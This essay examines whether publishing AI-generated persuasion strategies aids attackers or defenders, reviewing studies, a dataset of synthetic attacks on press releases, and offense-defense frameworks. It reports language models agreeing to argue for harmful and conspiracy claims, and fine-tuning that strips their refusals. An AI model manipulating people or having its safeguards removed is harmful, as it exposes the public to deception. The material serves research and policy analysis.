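# Does publishing AI-generated persuasion strategies help attackers or defenders?

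## Persuasion strategies produced by AI, and the case for publishing them

A persuasion strategy is a reusable way of changing what people believe or do, such as citing an authority, stirring up fear or presenting two options as if no others existed. A message applies a strategy once, to one topic and one audience. Advertisers, political campaigns and governments have long refined such strategies. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write persuasive text cheaply and in bulk, and researchers use them to produce strategies and to measure which ones work.

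Many of these researchers publish their results, usually arguing that people, platforms and governments can prepare for a technique once they have seen it. The arms-race objection is that publication speeds up propagandists and fraudsters more than it helps the people they target. The strength of this objection depends largely on what a research team releases, since giving strangers a statistical finding is very different from giving them a ready-to-run program.

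### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasive AI, define the main terms as nested categories. Influence, the broadest, is any change that one party causes in another's beliefs or behaviour, including by coercion. Persuasion is influence that works through a person's own thinking and deciding, and that the person can in principle resist. It divides into rational persuasion, which relies on reasons and evidence open to inspection, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Deception is manipulation that works by giving someone false beliefs. For example, a charity that publishes its accounts and asks for money uses rational persuasion, while a caller who invents a deadline so that a pensioner pays before thinking both manipulates and deceives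 her.

Jones and Bergen see no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. Many cases fall in between, and they give the example of a speaker who selects only the facts that support one side. They also leave open whether a language model can have intentions. They define deception by its effect on the listener, so a system can deceive without anyone having planned it.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, draws nearly the same distinctions and adds one between two kinds of harm. Any attempt at manipulation does "process harm" because it bypasses the target's reasoning. "Outcome harm" occurs only if the attempt changes a belief or decision to the target's detriment. The distinction matters in practice because a researcher can count the manipulative phrases in a text without learning whether it persuades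 anyone.

### Five things a publication can contain

A paper on AI persuasion gives away the least when it reports only a general finding. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) had language models reply to posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Nearly all the AI replies expressed trust in the poster, which human replies seldom did, and the models tended to match the social tone of the post. Paid raters then compared the AI replies with human comments that had changed the poster's mind, and in 83% of cases they judged the AI reply more likely to do so. These judgments were guesses, because the original posters never saw the AI replies. Readers learn that rapport seems to matter, which is useful to know, but they don't get a procedure for persuading someone.

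*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts Bayesian persuasion, a strategy from game theory, to ordinary conversation. In the classic version, a speaker who knows more than the listener commits to a policy on what to disclose. The listener knows the policy and updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. Suppose a buyer believes that 30 in every 100 used cars are sound, and will buy a car only if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. If the seller praises every car, she learns nothing and doesn't buy. If the seller instead praises all 30 sound cars and 30 of the 70 faulty ones, a praised car is 50% likely to be sound, so she buys 60 times in 100. Her reasoning is correct throughout, which makes it hard to say whether the seller has manipulated her.

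He and colleagues worked out how a speaker could convey such a policy during the conversation itself. When they supplied the relevant probabilities, a large model using the better of their two versions persuaded other language models in 98% of test cases, against 58% with a plain approach. When the model had to infer everything from the scenario, the rates were 96% and 84%. Because the listeners were language models, these figures are weak evidence of how often a person would agree.

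Someone who has a prompt, the written instruction that makes a model produce persuasive text, doesn't even have to apply a strategy themselves. Prompts vary greatly in how useful they are to a stranger. The prompt in Dönmez and Falenska's paper is a single plain sentence that anybody could have written, while other teams write long, layered instructions and sometimes don't publish them.

Researchers also release finished messages. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) announces a set of AI-written persuasive texts under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt them with attribution. Some collections include more than the texts. AIDA-UGent, a research group that maintains a list of persuasion resources, describes one from the AI company Anthropic that contains human-written and model-written arguments with a persuasiveness score for each, which provides evidence about what works.

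The remaining possibility is publishing a trained model. The public archive for *PersuaRealSim*, a simulated social network for studying how bots spread beliefs, includes a model that estimates how persuasive a message is. Its developers trained it on 46,846 r/ChangeMyView threads in which users had recorded whether their views changed. Such a model can rank a thousand drafts in the time a person takes to read one, though it can't write them.

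These categories are hard to keep separate. Someone with enough finished messages can work out the strategy behind them or train a model on them. A paper that leads with a general finding often also links to code and data, as Dönmez and Falenska's does.

### How AI systems produce strategies

The simplest method is to give a model a list of known techniques. Most researchers take their list from SemEval, a recurring series of shared tasks in which research teams test language software on the same data. The 2023 task covered 23 persuasion techniques in news articles, and its organisers still let newcomers register and obtain the data. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) names the six families of techniques: attack on reputation, distraction, manipulative wording, simplification, justification and call (urging the reader to act). *A Corpus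 of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) gives definitions with examples and adds appeal to pity and false equivalence, for a total of 25. Name calling, for example, means attaching a loaded label to a person or group instead of making an argument.

*PropaInsight* (2024) illustrates the method. The researchers had one model reduce real news articles to their objective facts, drew techniques at random from a list, and had a second model rewrite the facts as propaganda using those techniques. They produced 1,090 articles this way, mainly to train software that recognises propaganda. The procedure quickly applies existing strategies to new topics but doesn't find new strategies.

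Training can in principle go further. A developer has a model argue with many people, records each person's view before and after, and adjusts the model to make the kinds of reply that changed people's views more likely. Developers call this post-training because it follows the model's general training on language. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises a study of 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues, which found that post-training and prompting made models more persuasive. Jones and Bergen point out that training by reward has produced systems that play the board game Go better than their makers, and that a model rewarded for persuading might likewise find approaches its makers cannot explain.

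Two cheaper variants use a signal other than people's reported views. He and colleagues collected about 1,700 successful attempts by a large model and trained small models to imitate them. With one version of the strategy, the smallest model's success rate, again on AI listeners, rose from 51% to 95%. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a project that trained models on data from the Brexit referendum to write posts that would attract as much engagement as possible in polarised communities. Engagement is easy to count, but a post that people share has not necessarily changed anyone's mind.

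Training makes a model more persuasive but doesn't produce a written strategy. To get the strategy, researchers have to study the trained model's replies and work out what they have in common.

The remaining method is to try many variants and keep the ones that work, as marketers do when they test two slogans on two groups of customers. Akbulut and colleagues' study is an example of a careful comparison on real people. Across nine experiments in Britain, the United States and India, 10,101 participants rated their view of a question in public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while others read static information cards. Afterwards everyone rated the question again and made decisions with real consequences, one of them involving money. The model had instructions to use specific manipulative cues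 in one version, and only a hidden goal and a ban on inventing facts in another. It changed beliefs and behaviour, but by amounts that differed between topics and countries. How often it used manipulative cues did not consistently predict its success.

Experiments of that size are expensive, so researchers also test on simulated people, which are language models told to play a voter or a customer. Jones and Bergen cite work in which models' judgements of persuasiveness agreed fairly well with human ones. But in *Green Bots versus Red Bots*, Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues (2026) found that their simulated voters, despite having roughly the right party leanings, varied too little within each group and reproduced ideological stereotypes. This weakness matters more when searching for strategies, because a strategy that wins over simulated conservatives may suit a caricature of conservatives.

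### The dataset of attacks on press releases

A dataset from late 2025 illustrates the list-based method at scale, and also the choices that researchers make about release. Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, work at Aptima, a company in Massachusetts. They collected 972 press releases from ten American bodies, most of them in defence research: 100 from each, except for the intelligence research agency IARPA, which had only 72. For every release they had a language model write an attack with each of the 23 SemEval techniques, once as a formal press statement and once as a social media post. They repeated the exercise with three models, GPT-4, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The total follows by multiplication:

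972 releases × 23 techniques × 3 models × 2 media = 134,136 attacks.

Each attack is meant to diminish the key points of a press release. To see which moral values the attacks appealed to, Kao and colleagues counted words associated with care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Care words made up the largest share for GPT-4 (0.32) and Gemma 2 (0.42), while for Llama 3.1 loyalty words made up a slightly larger share (0.32) than care words (0.31). Purity words were rare for all three models.

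The researchers did not show these texts to readers or measure any change in opinion, so their term "attack" describes only what a text is for. The dataset is evidence that three fairly ordinary models will produce such texts on request, in every category, by the tens of thousands. It does not show whether any of the texts would damage an agency's standing, and Akbulut and colleagues' result is a reason not to infer that from the techniques alone. Kao and colleagues acknowledge that moral appeals may not match real-world outcomes.

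The researchers withheld the exact prompt because they write that revealing it could enable harmful applications, which they regard as the project's most serious ethical risk. They instead outline the prompt, which combined a description of one technique with guidance on point of view, argument and tone. Withholding it implies that the prompt is more dangerous than the 134,136 texts it produced. That is plausible if an attacker wants fresh attacks on a new target, but less so if the attacker wants material to train a model.

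Whether the full set of texts is public remains unconfirmed. The paper presents the dataset as a resource for agencies, individuals and future researchers, but neither the paper nor the preprint record that Kao and colleagues created on 23 November 2025 links to it. In a companion paper, *Proactive Defense* (2025), Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, most of whom also worked on the dataset, tested detection software on what they call an existing synthetic dataset of attacks. Their footnote points to a repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, but they do not state that it holds the whole collection.

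The team has since used the material for defense. In *Classifying Target Sentences for LLM-Generated Persuasion Attacks in Press Releases*, Kao, Bautista and colleagues (2026) trained software to predict which sentences in a press release an AI-written attack would target. The likely targets were prominent sentences that carry explicit commitments, and a press officer who knows this can word them more carefully before publication.

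### Attackers and defenders

An attacker is anyone who would use a strategy to influence people against their interests. Jones and Bergen's review mentions political campaigns, fraud, phishing (messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords) and firms that sell propaganda as a service. Attackers have different goals. A state propaganda unit tries to shift or confuse opinion across a population and can wait months for results. A fraudster only needs to persuade one person to pay that day. A propaganda firm wants to produce large volumes for its clients at low cost. A political campaign is an attacker only when it works against its audience's interests, which most of the time it does not.

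Defenders are just as varied. The people attackers target want to notice when someone is trying to manipulate them. Educators want clear examples, and platforms want software that can flag manipulation among millions of posts. AI developers need to know whether their models will manipulate on request. Regulators need evidence of harm because the European Union's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues explain, prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission also trains its own models to detect persuasion techniques, using a collection of news articles in six European languages described on its Knowledge4Policy page *Dataset and model*.

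The press-release dataset shows how much the labels depend on one's point of view. Its defenders are mostly military and intelligence research bodies protecting their reputations, and Kao and colleagues use the term "reputation armor". One of the ten defenders, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, also funded Volkova and colleagues' companion study. A hostile reply to a Pentagon press release may be manipulation or a citizen's fair criticism in strong words, and software trained on synthetic attacks will not always distinguish the two. Volkova and colleagues acknowledge that their system could suppress legitimate dissent.

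### Why researchers publish

The most intuitive reason to publish is to warn people. Kao and colleagues argue that organisations do not know how language models build competing narratives, and so can only react after the fact. *When Agents Persuade* (2026), a study of propaganda written by language models, makes a similar case and weighs it against the risk of informing malicious actors. It concludes that publicising the danger can lead to more responsible use of the models, and that doing so may help attackers only marginally because the experiment used trivial challenges. The researchers offer their dataset on request, so they can at least ask who wants it.

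Software that detects manipulation needs labeled examples to learn from, and labeling them by hand is slow. *MisSynth* (2025) reports that training on AI-written logical fallacies raised a small open model's F1 score on a standard fallacy classification test by more than 35 percentage points. F1 combines the share of real cases a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The researchers released the synthetic fallacies publicly. This is the most concrete benefit measured in this literature, though the study measured a classifier's performance on a benchmark, not whether fewer people are fooled.

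Defences also need testing, and a shared set of attacks lets different teams test theirs on equal terms. Volkova and colleagues found that several detectors reliably recognised appeals to authority and to fear, but F1 scores for red herrings, which change the subject, were often below 0.20 (the maximum is 1). Finding that gap required a varied set of attacks. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), which tests whether fallacious arguments mislead language models, concedes that attackers could use both its arguments and the prompts that generated them, but still calls public release "essential". It draws on the practice in computer security of disclosing flaws so that others can repair them. The comparison fits this benchmark fairly well, since developers can retrain a model that is misled by bad arguments.

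Publication also allows scientific scrutiny. Claims about how persuasive AI has become influence company policies and legislation, and outsiders can check them only if they can repeat the work. Akbulut and colleagues published their protocols and materials so that others could run the same evaluation on other models. Open tests also let outsiders compare companies. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues report that recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic almost always refused to argue for extreme positions, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. The companies had little incentive to publicize this difference.

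Some of the published work aims to make persuasion more effective, which fits poorly with the emphasis on defence. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025) describes a model that predicts which messages will persuade, and calls it a dual-use dilemma. The hoped-for benefit is "more responsible and effective messaging strategies", which would help a health ministry write a better vaccination leaflet but would help the ministry's opponents in the same way.

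## The arms-race objection, premise by premise

Researchers who work on persuasion often admit that others could misuse their results, usually in a short paragraph near the end of a paper. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) found that most papers consider misuse only as an afterthought, if at all. That leaves the arms-race objection vague and hard to test. In full, it has four premises:

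1. The publication contains knowledge that attackers would not soon have had without it.
2. Attackers can take this knowledge up, meaning that they come across it, understand it and put it to use.
3. Lack of such knowledge is what limits them.
4. Defenders gain less from the publication than attackers do, or gain later.

Therefore the publication adds harm on balance.

If premises 1 to 3 all hold, attackers will do more harm than they would have without the publication. All three are needed. Attackers gain nothing from a strategy they already use or cannot apply, and a new strategy is of little use to a propagandist whose posts nobody reads. Premise 3 need not hold completely, because attackers can be short of knowledge, money and an audience all at once. More knowledge only has to let them do noticeably more harm.

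Premise 4 compares this added harm with the harm that defenders prevent because of the same publication. The conclusion follows if defenders prevent less, but a delay in their benefit isn't enough to establish it, because a defence that arrives a year late and then works for decades may prevent more harm than attackers caused in that year. An argument from delay therefore needs estimates of how long the delay is and how long the defence will last.

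The conclusion also doesn't imply that researchers should not publish, because a study can add some harm and still be worth publishing for what it teaches about how people think or how AI companies behave.

### What each version of the objection needs

A critic needs all four premises when a team discovers a previously unknown strategy, for instance by studying a model that training has made unusually persuasive.

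An objection based on cost assumes less, because it can hold even if attackers already know the strategy. They may still lack the time or staff to use it widely. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which deals with AI agents that break into computers, argues that when research makes attacks cheaper, "even minor improvements without scientific novelty become alarming". On this version, premise 1 claims that attackers would not soon have had a tool as cheap, and premise 3 claims that labour limits them. The decision by Kao and colleagues to withhold their prompt makes sense mainly on this version, since the 23 techniques behind their dataset were already on a public list.

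*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) describes a similar danger in its own design. The system splits persuasion into planning, choosing evidence and rebutting the other side. An attacker could build a system that keeps improving its manipulation by connecting these parts to profiles of individual users and to automatic tests of which message works best. Each part may be familiar, but publishing the design saves the attacker the work of assembling them.

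The objection can also apply to a whole literature. A hundred papers may together add a great deal to what is already published even if each adds almost nothing, so premise 1 can be true of the field even when it is false of every individual paper. This argument supports a common policy on publishing, but it gives little reason to criticize any one team.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people plant posts for AI search engines to cite, defends its own publication on several grounds. Firms already sell such manipulation, which counts against premise 1. The measurements should be more useful to defenders, who need them to set priorities, than to manipulators, who can buy the know-how. This counts against premise 4. The researchers also withhold their templates for generating posts, which lowers uptake.

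However, the existence of a market is a weak reply to the objection about cost. If manipulators now pay for a working method, a free one would save them money. Withholding the templates is a better reply.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

The best-known framework for judging these premises, Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), predates the current wave of research on AI persuasion. They wrote it during a dispute over OpenAI's decision to release its text generator GPT-2 in stages. Both sides had borrowed their arguments from computer security, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments applied to AI. They ask whether publishing a piece of knowledge causes more misuse than it prevents, and call this its offence-defence balance, after the international relations term for the relative ease of attacking and defending.

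How much attackers gain from a publication depends partly on whether they would have had the knowledge anyway. They might discover it themselves, which is more likely if they employ good researchers. They might learn it from other attackers, for example on a forum where fraudsters trade scripts. Or they might read it in another team's paper. Researchers often use this last possibility to excuse their own publication, arguing that someone else will soon publish if they don't.

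Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should not justify publishing on the grounds that another team would publish anyway. If ten teams all reason this way, all ten will publish, even when it would be better if none did. They tell researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

If a team withholds its paper but cannot influence the other nine, it delays nobody, and defenders lose whatever help the paper would have given them. The question is better suited to a funder or a journal, which can set rules for many teams at once, than to a single laboratory.

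How much attackers gain also depends on what Shevlane and Dafoe call absorption and application capacity, or uptake for short. Attackers have to follow the research and have whatever else they need to apply it. Dönmez and Falenska, for example, concede that developers could use their findings to train more persuasive models for harmful purposes, but those developers would also need data, computing power and skilled staff. Defensive knowledge can sometimes serve an attack too. Attackers can use a description of how software detects manipulation to learn which phrases to avoid.

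Publishing a finding helps moderately capable attackers most, because weak ones cannot apply it and very capable ones could have discovered it without help. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". Its limits depend on what the researchers release. An insight that only a handful of scientists could have had would help even the strongest attackers, while code that anyone can run also helps people with almost no skill. In persuasion, a general finding about what works is probably most useful to a propaganda firm with its own analysts, and a tested prompt is probably most useful to a lone fraudster.

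For defenders, too, the effect depends on what they would have known anyway and what they can apply. A publication can give them an insight or simply alert them to a threat, but the alert adds nothing if they already know about the threat. Unlike attackers, defenders also need someone to work on a solution after reading the paper, and an effective solution has to exist. It then has to reach the people who need it, which is easier when one company can change its website than when millions of people have to change a habit.

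These extra requirements explain why the balance differs between fields. A programmer can often fix a software flaw within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build better shelters against a bomb.

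Shevlane and Dafoe expect publishing AI research to help attackers more, relative to defenders, than publishing software flaws does. AI imitates human behaviour, so its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. Recognising colleagues by voice is a useful habit, and it can't be patched like software. Persuasion strategies seem an especially clear example of this problem. An appeal to authority works because trusting doctors and engineers is usually sensible.

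They also doubt that detection solves the problem. Attackers can train their systems to evade a detector, and screening every phone call for artificial voices would require surveillance and produce false alarms. The large technology companies that have to build many of the defences employ their own AI researchers, so they might well have made the discovery without the publication.

They tentatively conclude that the security value of publishing AI research "will be net negative in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. They do not estimate the fraction, and they call their analysis preliminary. They accept that many misuses will have some remedy. Because they consider only deliberate misuse and leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and outside scrutiny of laboratories, they want their conclusion to be one input to a decision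 about publishing.

Computer security specialists have mostly favoured openness for their own tools. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) gives two reasons to study tools such as encrypted messaging openly, even though criminals use them. The functions that criminals misuse also protect dissidents and journalists, and researchers can only reduce harms that they have studied. The second reason also applies to persuasion. The first applies much less, because manipulating someone, unlike encrypting a message, protects nobody.

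### The framework as a formula

Shevlane and Dafoe give no formula. The following one is this reference's own rendering of their framework, for each side separately:

effect of publication = (1 − chance of having the knowledge anyway) × uptake × harm added or averted

For attackers, the three terms correspond to premises 1, 2 and 3. The third term is the harm they would add if they all used the strategy, and it is small if something other than knowledge holds them back. For defenders, the third term is the harm they would avert if they all used what they learned. Premise 4 is that the attackers' result is larger than the defenders'.

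Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side has an 80% chance of having the knowledge anyway, which leaves a 0.2 chance that it would not. Attackers have an uptake of 0.3 and would add 100 units of harm. Defenders would avert 500 units, but their uptake is only 0.05 because few of them read research papers.

Attackers: 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6 units of harm added.

Defenders: 0.2 × 0.05 × 500 = 5 units of harm averted.

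Publication therefore adds one unit of net harm. If the defenders' uptake rises to 0.06, publication has no net effect, and above 0.06 it reduces harm. A rise of just over one percentage point would reverse the result, and probably no one can measure uptake that precisely.

The example also shows a gap in the common reply that attackers already know these strategies. If the chance of knowing them anyway rises from 80% to 90% for both attackers and defenders, the harm falls to 3 and the benefit to 2.5, so publication still does more harm than good. Changing that conclusion requires showing that attackers are more likely than defenders to know the strategies already.

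The last term can account for delay. If defenders spend half of the strategy's useful life preparing, they avert 250 units instead of 500, and their uptake must then exceed 0.12 for publication to reduce harm.

The formula treats each side as one actor, which is misleading when its members differ as much as attackers do. More invented numbers show how the Goldilocks zone arises:

| Attacker | Chance of having the knowledge anyway | Uptake | (1 − chance) × uptake |
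|---|---|---|---|
| State propaganda unit | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Propaganda firm | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Lone fraudster | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The firm gains most, although the state unit is better at using strategies and the fraudster is less likely to know them already. The last column averages about 0.15. Averaging the chance and the uptake over all three attackers before multiplying would give about 0.28, which is too high because the attackers best able to use a strategy are also the most likely to have it already. A careful estimate would add up separate results for each kind of attacker and defender.

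Arguments alone cannot replace such estimates. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collected nine arguments from the literature that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do.

### How later work revises the framework

The main revision is to compare a publication with what attackers could already do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) examine the marginal risk of AI models that anyone can download, meaning the risk a release adds to what closed models, web search and older tools already allow. Their method has six steps: identifying the threat and the likely attackers, describing the existing risk, describing the existing defences, giving evidence that the release adds risk, estimating how easily defenders could respond, and stating the assumptions. Kapoor and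 colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

Kapoor and colleagues want analysts to consider existing defences and to anticipate new ones, including some built with the same technology. Existing defences matter for persuasion because an email filter can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it, so a publication that helps attackers write such messages may add little harm. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. A single verdict on publishing persuasion research is therefore unlikely to suit both phishing and election propaganda.

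Judging a release by its marginal risk conflicts with Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to ignore what other teams will publish. An analyst who compares each release with everything already available can approve a long series of small increases in risk that add up to a large one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends that companies or regulators first set how much risk they will tolerate. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe similarly advise researchers to judge the family of methods that may grow out of a paper, because later work can remove the weaknesses that make an early version harmless. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also says that a comparison on the day a downloadable model is released does not settle how much harm the model may cause once people have modified it.

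Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, examine AI systems and the society around them rather than publications. They list six influences on the balance between attackers and defenders: a system's capabilities, who has access to it, how easily people can adapt it, how its makers distribute it, the safeguards on it and the social setting. They believe that attackers often have the advantage, since exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than guarding against all of them. They support this with examples and earlier literature but don't measure it. They also observe that people with little technical knowledge or poor internet access may be unable to use AI to protect themselves, a problem that an average figure for defenders' uptake would hide.

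### A one-off gain or a race

The formula describes one exchange, in which attackers and defenders both learn something and use it. If attackers benefit more, their gain is a one-off. In a race, each side's move provokes the other's next move. Suppose fraudsters adopt a published script for winning trust over the phone. Banks warn customers about the script, the fraudsters reword it because customers have started to hang up, and the banks issue a new warning. The formula's result for the first exchange is little help in predicting how such a sequence ends.

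An arms race is not necessarily worse for defenders than a one-off gain for attackers. Attackers keep their whole advantage if defenders never respond, and may lose some of it each time defenders do. The existence of a race therefore does not settle premise 4. It is still a reason for caution, because even defensive work can provoke attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that well-meant research on AI defences may also speed up attacks, and treats how to steer the balance between attack and defence as an open question.

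Two sides can also improve together without racing. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a contest over software flaws in which an AI company decides when to give each side its newest model. The attacker has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. The defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. Each side attempts one step a week, and better models make success more likely.

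The study's success rates for five successive models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, imply that the attacker's expected time to a working exploit falls from about 39 weeks to 7. The defender's time to a released repair falls from about 35 weeks to 10, so the attacker goes from being slower than the defender to being faster. Users then need about nine more weeks to install the repair, whichever model the two sides have. When both sides always receive the same model, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, but the defender's losses barely change, from 13.79 to 13.22 units.

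Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. In their model, a third party supplies the improvements and neither side's progress causes the other's, so it isn't strictly a race. One part of the model is closer to a true race, because once the defender releases a repair, the attacker can study it to locate the flaw. A published manipulation detector could help attackers in the same way.

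Giving the newest model to the defender first lowers the modeled losses from 13.22 to 9.47 units. The head start produced this reduction, which supports the part of premise 4 about timing. The direction of the result is more credible than its size, because the success rates came from GPT-5.1 playing five security experts. A head start is harder to arrange for persuasion. Researchers can brief a platform in confidence before they publish, but they cannot warn the whole public without telling attackers too.

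To show a real race over persuasion strategies, a researcher would need dated records of what both sides did. Attackers would have to change their methods after a defence came into use, in a way that defeats that defence, and more so on platforms that use it than on platforms that don't. Defenders would then have to respond to that change. Growing skill on both sides would not be enough to show a race, because everyone may have switched to a newer model. To hold a publication responsible, the researcher would also need some trace of it in the attackers' methods, such as its wording or code.

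A laboratory result shows that such an exchange is at least possible. Shevlane and Dafoe report that the makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, used a detector to discard the articles it recognised. The remaining articles were harder to detect until the detector had trained on many of them. But the same team ran both sides of the contest, and it is still unclear whether real propagandists would go to the same trouble.

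## Whether attackers already know the strategies

A common reply to the arms-race objection is that attackers have nothing to learn from researchers. Salesmen, preachers and swindlers worked out most persuasion techniques long before computers existed, and anyone can look up a public catalogue such as SemEval's list of 23 techniques. Attackers can also ask a chatbot to write the message without consulting a catalogue. If this reply is right, premise 1 is false, because publication gives attackers nothing they would otherwise lack.

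The reply depends on two assumptions, that AI models will help attackers and that researchers have found little that isn't already in the catalogues. Recent experiments have tested both.

### Asking a model to persuade

In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) measured how often models agree to persuade. They assembled 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories, ranging from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and calls for torture or mass murder. They asked each model to argue for the statements in conversations with GPT-4o, which played a person who disagreed. GPT-4o also judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade, and its judgments matched human raters' judgments in 84% of a sample.

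Every model argued for the harmless statements, and most argued for nearly all the controversial claims and conspiracy theories. GPT-4o also argued for 59 of the 100 clearly harmful statements, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus did so in about 30% of cases. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to help carry out the same harmful acts, it refused every time. OpenAI had evidently trained it to refuse to help with crimes, but had done much less to stop it from persuading other people to commit them.

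In February 2026 Kowal and colleagues repeated the test on newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which almost always refused extreme requests, refused to argue for conspiracy theories only 15–20% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro complied with about 90% of requests on the harmful statements when it was set to reason briefly before answering, and about 25% when it was set to reason for longer. In a student project from early 2026, *Reproducing FAR.AI's study on LLMs*, Begmuratov found that four downloadable models argued for conspiracy theories 85–100% of the time. These figures may already be out of date, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models and the rates for Google's models rose and fell sharply from one release to the next.

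Refusals are also fairly easy to remove. Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o through a service that OpenAI offers to customers. The share of harmful requests the model refused fell from between 9% and 39%, depending on the topic, to 2% or less.

Models will therefore seldom refuse to help an attacker argue for a political position or spread a conspiracy theory, and an attacker who wants to recruit for a terrorist group can find or make a model that agrees to help. But the tests only counted attempts to persuade another model, so they don't show that anyone would be persuaded.

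Attackers also need to know less about persuasion if they have a model that complies with harmful requests. A fraudster doesn't have to understand why appeals to authority work if the model uses them unprompted. But the model may not choose the most effective strategy on its own, and then a publication that identifies that strategy still helps the fraudster.

### What the largest experiment found

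The study of 76,977 people mentioned earlier provides the best estimate of how much such a publication is worth. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had British adults discuss political issues with a language model. The journal *Science* published the study later that year as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. (Felix Simon, an Oxford academic, gives a figure of more than 42,000 participants in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). The larger number may count some people more than once, since the study comprised several rounds of conversations.)

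Participants rated their agreement with a position on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with the model, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points. For each conversation, the researchers drew the model's instructions at random from a set of strategies established in earlier work on political persuasion. They compared these strategies with a basic instruction that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could.

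The basic instruction moved opinions by 8.34 points. The best strategy tested, which told the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence, moved them by 10.60. Someone who knew nothing about persuasion would therefore have achieved nearly four-fifths of that effect by typing one sentence. Two well-known strategies did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, a long and sympathetic conversation that draws out the listener's experiences.

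Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade, first by having them imitate about 9,000 successful conversations. They then used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply will change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. These and other changes produced the following gains.

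| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies (downloadable models) | 2.32 |
| Instruction to supply facts, compared with the basic instruction | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in a model's general training | 1.59 |
| Reward model picks the replies (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| Personalisation to the listener's views and background | 0.43 |
| Imitation of successful conversations | 0.26 (not distinguishable from zero) |

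Personalisation, which many people fear most, added little. The number of factual claims in a conversation mattered much more, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also led them to make more claims.

The extra claims were less reliable. Across the whole study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to invent information produced more errors but no more persuasion, so the errors seem to be a by-product of the strategy and not the reason it works. They are a bigger obstacle for defenders than for attackers, because a health ministry, unlike a propagandist, can't send out messages in which more than a third of the claims are false.

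### What was new in it

The idea that facts persuade was not new, since the instruction came from earlier literature. The new finding was the ranking of strategies, which human researchers produced through experiments with the models. An attacker who reads the study learns which strategy to choose and which two to avoid, an advantage of a little over two points compared with knowing nothing. An attacker with a large audience could learn this by trying several instructions and comparing the results.

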